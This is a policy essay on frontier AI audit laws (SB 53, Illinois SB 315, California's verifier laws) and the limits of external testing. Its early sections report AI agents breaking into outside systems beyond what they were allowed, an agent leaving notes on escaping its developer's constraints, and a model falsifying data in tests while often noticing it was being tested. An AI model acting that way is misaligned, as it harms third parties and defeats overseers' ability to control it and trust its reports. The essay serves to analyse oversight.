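Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. The Iowa Attorney General's Office and 14 counterparts wrote that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI. Citing press reports, they also alleged earlier warnings: one agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and the monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

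To its credit, OpenAI then confirmed its role and published a detailed account. But the public already knew about the break-in, and the attorneys general could not tell whether OpenAI would have announced an attack that no victim had noticed.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its tests. No victim had publicly accused it before then. Help Net Security reports that a set-up mistake had left a test environment run by another company connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the first of these events may have gone undisclosed for about three months. Anthropic found the problem only when it reviewed its own tests after the news from OpenAI, so the delay seems to have occurred mainly because it had not looked earlier.

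In late September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

AISI itself caused another incident between July 25 and 28, when models in its hacking tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. CyberScoop reports that AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. AISI says it contained the problem about an hour after discovering it. In August it reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over a maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

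SB 53 would probably have required developers to report few, if any, of these events. If no one is killed or injured, an incident of this sort must be reported only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | Would a developer have to report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The victim disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed its role | Possibly, if the agents deceived OpenAI |
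| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic disclosed it | Probably not, because a set-up mistake had already opened the way to the internet |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | The prime minister confirmed it | Probably not, unless the agent deceived OpenAI |
| Models act against real people during AISI's tests | AISI disclosed it | Probably not, because the known deception targeted outsiders and AISI is not a developer |

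In the Hugging Face case, the state could argue that notes about escaping OpenAI's constraints were part of an attempt to subvert the company's controls. OpenAI could answer that leaving notes isn't the same as deceiving the company.

Even a reportable incident would have gone to a state office, and the public would have seen only anonymised figures. The outside testers who evaluated these models before release did not discover the incidents either. They were testing the models, not auditing how the companies ran experiments.

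### How external tests go wrong

Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo had run the same test only 100 times on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of those runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing Astra falsify data even once (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰).

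More runs would not have resolved every uncertainty. At the highest level of reasoning, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that, given how often the model showed this awareness and how little time there was for testing, a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. AISI ran out of time to check how GPT-6 Astra's abilities would affect monitoring during longer tasks, so it made no claim about whether monitors would catch the model.

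Computing power also limits external testing. AISI has found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured ability. An outside tester with a small budget can therefore make a model look safer than it is, just as a developer can with weak elicitation.

Testers also need the developer's consent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR understood that the team would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes to its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that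 uses such information.

AISI is more financially independent because the British government funds it, but it works with OpenAI under a voluntary agreement that the company could end. Private evaluators may depend on developers for both access and income. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that she wants companies and governments to pool funding for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

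Finally, testers make mistakes. AISI turned on internet access for its July tests so that the models could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. But according to OpenAI, AISI did not explicitly tell the models how they could use that access, and identified this as a possible cause of the incident. The simulated network in AISI's December results had a misconfigured router, which gave the models an easier route than AISI had intended. They might have succeeded without it, but the test cannot establish that.

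Some of these mistakes come from trying to make tests realistic. Cutting off a model's internet access prevents it from attacking strangers, but testers then can't observe how it would behave with a connection. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it can run them safely. A pause would reduce the danger to third parties, but if it lasted, the public would know less about what the models can do.

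AISI designed a better supply-chain evaluation for GPT-6 Astra by modelling it on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects. If the organisations involved had kept those incidents secret, AISI might not have known to look for the behaviour. AISI acknowledged that finding entirely new kinds of failure was still an unsolved problem.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence of how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Highly polluting factories there had to submit yearly reports from private auditors, whom the factories hired themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories, and the researchers randomly selected about half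 for new rules:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors, and the technicians checked some of those auditors' readings too. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

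Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Firms that audited factories in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so their conduct depended on the incentives and not simply on whether a firm was honest. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

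Repeat measurements can strongly deter falsification even when they cover only a small share of the work. If a technician has a 20% chance of repeating any reading, and an auditor falsifies five, the chance that at least one of the five is checked is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). However, the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Frontier AI would be harder to audit in this way. Two competent teams may elicit different levels of ability from the same model, whereas a technician can measure the same chimney again with standard equipment. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, and few organisations can test frontier models. But a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests, and a central fund could pay both teams.

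Gujarat also had legal pollution limits and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding them, so an honest report could lead to a penalty. Under SB 53, a bad test result has consequences only if the developer's own framework provides for them.

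## Laws that add an audit to disclosure

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), copies most of SB 53 and adds a yearly compliance audit like those that California and New York had dropped. California has since set up a system for approving AI auditors but does not yet require developers to hire one.

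### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53 and requires a framework to cover the same ten subjects. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the duty applies.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires developers to follow their frameworks, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use risks and avoid misleading statements. A different section requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so auditors may not have to check whether a developer reported every incident. Lawmakers may have meant audits to cover incident reporting, because the act elsewhere refers to such audits as if it required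 them.

Developers must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. To protect their secrets, they may make the auditor read documents on company premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Without notes, an auditor will find it hard to compare hundreds of pages of test logs with a system card.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. But no state body approves auditors, or assigns them to companies as the researchers did in the Gujarat experiment. A developer that dislikes a report can pay the full fee and hire someone else the next year.

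The auditor's report must contain:

- a finding on whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the authority it gives to the senior staff responsible for them;
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

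Under the Illinois law, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so they may not see the evidence behind a finding. The clause that lawmakers deleted from California's SB 53 would have given the public much less, since only the Attorney General would have received a summary. But it would have required auditors to list any promises too unclear to check, which the Illinois law does not.

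The maximum penalty for a developer is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. A developer that skipped its audits for three years would save $15 million and risk at most $7 million in penalties, if each missed audit counted as one violation. It would also have to explain the missing reports to customers and journalists.

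### How a developer could pass with a weak framework

Alder could pass this audit without improving its virology test. Suppose its framework requires only a test before each release, a threshold of 50% and a committee's signature. An auditor who sees the logs and the minutes will then find that Alder substantially complied. The act does not require the auditor to query the model or to object that the framework never mentions web search.

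Suppose Rowan promises in its framework to test with web search, to hold back any model that scores 40% or more, and to have an outside team repeat the test. Rowan does all this, but the outside team finishes a week after the release. Its auditor may have to report a material deviation, which would make Rowan look worse than Alder even though Rowan's test was much better. Rowan's lawyers might suggest a less ambitious framework.

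The audit would be much better at catching selective reporting. An auditor who asked for the complete logs would probably notice any runs that Alder had left out of its report. The section under audit also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a determined auditor could argue that a test without web search gave Alder no reasonable basis for its claim about novices. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has little reason to read the prohibition so broadly.

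### Why the audit requirement passed in Illinois

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110–0 six days later. The bill had been in the legislature since January 2025 under the title "Business-Tech" and appears to have begun as a placeholder. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on May 11, so opponents had little time to organise. The Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups opposed it.

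These votes weaken several explanations for why earlier audit requirements failed. Auditors were still scarce in May 2026, so Illinois delayed its audit requirement until 2028. To protect trade secrets, it allowed companies to redact documents and have them read on company premises. President Trump had issued his order against state AI laws five months earlier, but the threat of a federal challenge did not stop the legislature.

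Legal exposure also looks like a weaker reason for developers to oppose audits than it did. An Illinois audit report can give the Attorney General a list of violations, yet two of the companies most likely to be audited supported the bill. They may have judged the risk to be small, since a developer writes its own framework and the auditor checks only for "substantial" compliance.

Lobbying probably still matters, but trade groups may have less influence when the leading developers disagree with them. Anthropic registered as a supporter of California's SB 53 only after the audit clause was removed, though other parts of the bill had changed too.

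The best explanation is that legislators trade away whatever is easiest to lose. In 2025 disclosure was new, so sponsors could drop audits and still say their law was the first of its kind. By 2026 two states already required disclosure, so the audit was the main thing an Illinois law could add. The bill was also undemanding in other ways. The law firm Akerman called it "intentionally modest" and noted that it concerns risks few people would want to leave unregulated. The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain the votes, because it happened after them, in July. Still, Illinois is a single case, and the legislature's speed may have mattered as much as anything in the bill.

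### California's voluntary system

Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems and models. According to a press release on the California State Senate website, the arrangement is voluntary and takes effect on January 1. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited.

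Supporters expect companies to volunteer for audits because certification would benefit them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that companies would gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom is an interested party, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the bill's source. Its argument is close to the economic theory of unravelling, in which companies with good results want someone to confirm them and customers grow suspicious of companies without that confirmation. However, the most dangerous developers may be the ones that decline an audit.

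The legal benefit was originally more definite. In April 2025 the law firm Pillsbury wrote that the bill might give certified developers an affirmative defence, which is a reason for a court to reject a claim even if the facts alleged are true. This defence would encourage audits, but it would be dangerous if the certificate were easy to get, because someone injured by Alder's model could lose in court because Alder had passed a weak assessment. Brundage and colleagues point out that even without such a defence, an audit can help a company show that it took reasonable care.

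How much readers learn from a certificate depends on the standards the verifiers apply. In a 2026 analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two sets of standards. The minimum set would cover compliance with California law, and the advanced set would identify systems that substantially exceeded it. If verifiers applied only the minimum set, readers would learn little more about Alder from a certificate than from an Illinois audit.

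### What California's expert group recommended

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. State officials must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). In the order, Newsom also asked whether the law should place verifiers inside frontier developers' offices. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

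California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in November, after consulting four outside experts. They go much further than the Illinois law. They call for state safety standards and compulsory independent testing, so a developer could no longer pass by following a weak framework of its own. According to the Governor of California, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

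CalMatters reports that under the recommendations, California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient one. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection, and the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

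One proposal, a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, could work against the others. It would help fund CalCompute, a public computing project. The surcharge would do little harm if audits were compulsory, but it would make voluntary audits more expensive. The legislature returns on December 7 and could change or ignore any of these proposals.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding kind of audit in January 2026, six months before Illinois acted. For each type of risk, auditors would verify the company's claims, then judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. On this view, a framework or system card gives auditors specific claims to check, and readers cannot be confident in those claims until someone with access to non-public evidence has checked them.

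The proposal sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how far they can rely on a result. Auditors at higher levels see more and take less on trust. Applied to Alder, the levels might work like this:

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor might find at Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | The model scores 58% with better elicitation |
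| 2: moderate assurance | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff interviews; the ability to remove all safeguards | Twenty test runs are missing from the report |
| 3: high assurance | Several years | The model's full internal workings, and authority to examine any area of concern | Staff are using a riskier unreleased model inside the company |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Someone has falsified the test logs |

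Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say a few audits have already reached the first level, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage. They expected the second level to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. The top two levels need methods that don't exist yet.

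An Illinois audit is hard to place on this scale. The auditor assesses internal controls, which resembles part of the second level, but may never have access to the model, which even the first level requires.

The proposal also asks auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest. A company might have a well-protected public product and a more dangerous version that only its staff use. It might also switch on a new tool or relax a filter after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each one to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when they no longer hold. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, and Alder might release several models in that time.

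Private firms would do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. A public authority would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for accountants. Illinois has not created such an authority. Some of the researchers work for organisations that could be paid to do these audits, including Apollo Research and METR, so they have a financial interest in the outcome, as accountants did in 1933. They disclose their affiliations and recommend finding ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

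### Voluntary promises and federal bills

Some developers have promised more than any state requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of frontier models. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator at Alder could watch all thirty test runs as they happened instead of reconstructing them from logs a year later.

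The value of such a promise depends on what the evaluators may see and publish, and whether the developer can dismiss them. A developer could make its promise more credible by writing it into its frontier AI framework. SB 53 would then require the developer to keep the promise, at least until it changed the framework.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord could make outside auditing normal among the largest companies, but a company that ignored it would face no penalty under the accord itself.

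A federal law could impose a real duty. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Trahan's office dated July 22, defines independent verification organisations and uses the same computing threshold as the states. Developers have also proposed federal systems, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two that were published eight days apart. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, while OpenAI's would not let a federal evaluator stop a release. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's system would need does not exist yet.

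The Illinois law lets a developer follow designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires, so a federal copy of SB 53 would not qualify. Congress could still override the Illinois law altogether.

### Objections on cost, auditor supply and false confidence

Audits cost money and take safety staff's time. At the invented price of $5 million, an audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law 1% of its annual revenue. Alder, which earns $100 million a day, would earn that much in 72 minutes. Cost is therefore a better objection to auditing start-ups than large frontier developers. Delay could matter more if an audit had to finish before each release, but Illinois doesn't require that. Brundage and colleagues argue that voluntary audits penalise responsible companies,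 because careless competitors avoid the expense.

The supply of auditors is a more serious problem. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that enforcement will be weak if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies concerned. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for a related reason, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. It said the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them "will breed distrust".

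The Transparency Coalition replied at the same hearing that businesses could not work without audited accounts. AI auditing lacks the standards this comparison relies on. A stronger argument is that Congress required financial audits before accounting standards were mature, which gave people a reason to develop them. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting several organisations combine their expertise on one audit. Illinois has allowed about 18 months for this. But it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and nobody has yet written an accepted standard for a frontier AI framework, so two auditors could still reach opposite findings about the same company in 2028.

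The hardest objection to answer is that audits create false confidence. In the earlier calculation, a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the developer's test caught 40% of dangerous models. Readers who suspected that half of all developers ran three tests and published only the most reassuring result put the chance of danger at about 16% after a "safe" report. A compliance audit confirming that the developer ran only the one test it had planned would lower that to 13%, a modest gain.

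If readers mistook the audit for an independent test that catches 80% of dangerous models, they would estimate the chance that the model is dangerous at about 3% (0.024 ÷ 0.824), when it was still 13%. A customer or a government might then rely on the model in ways nobody would have accepted before the audit.

Illinois could reduce this risk by requiring the published summary to state on its first page whether the auditor had tested the model. Auditors must already describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, so a careful reader of Alder's audit could see that nobody had tested the model. But many people will read only the company's announcement that it passed. Much of the public similarly believes that a clean financial audit rules out fraud.
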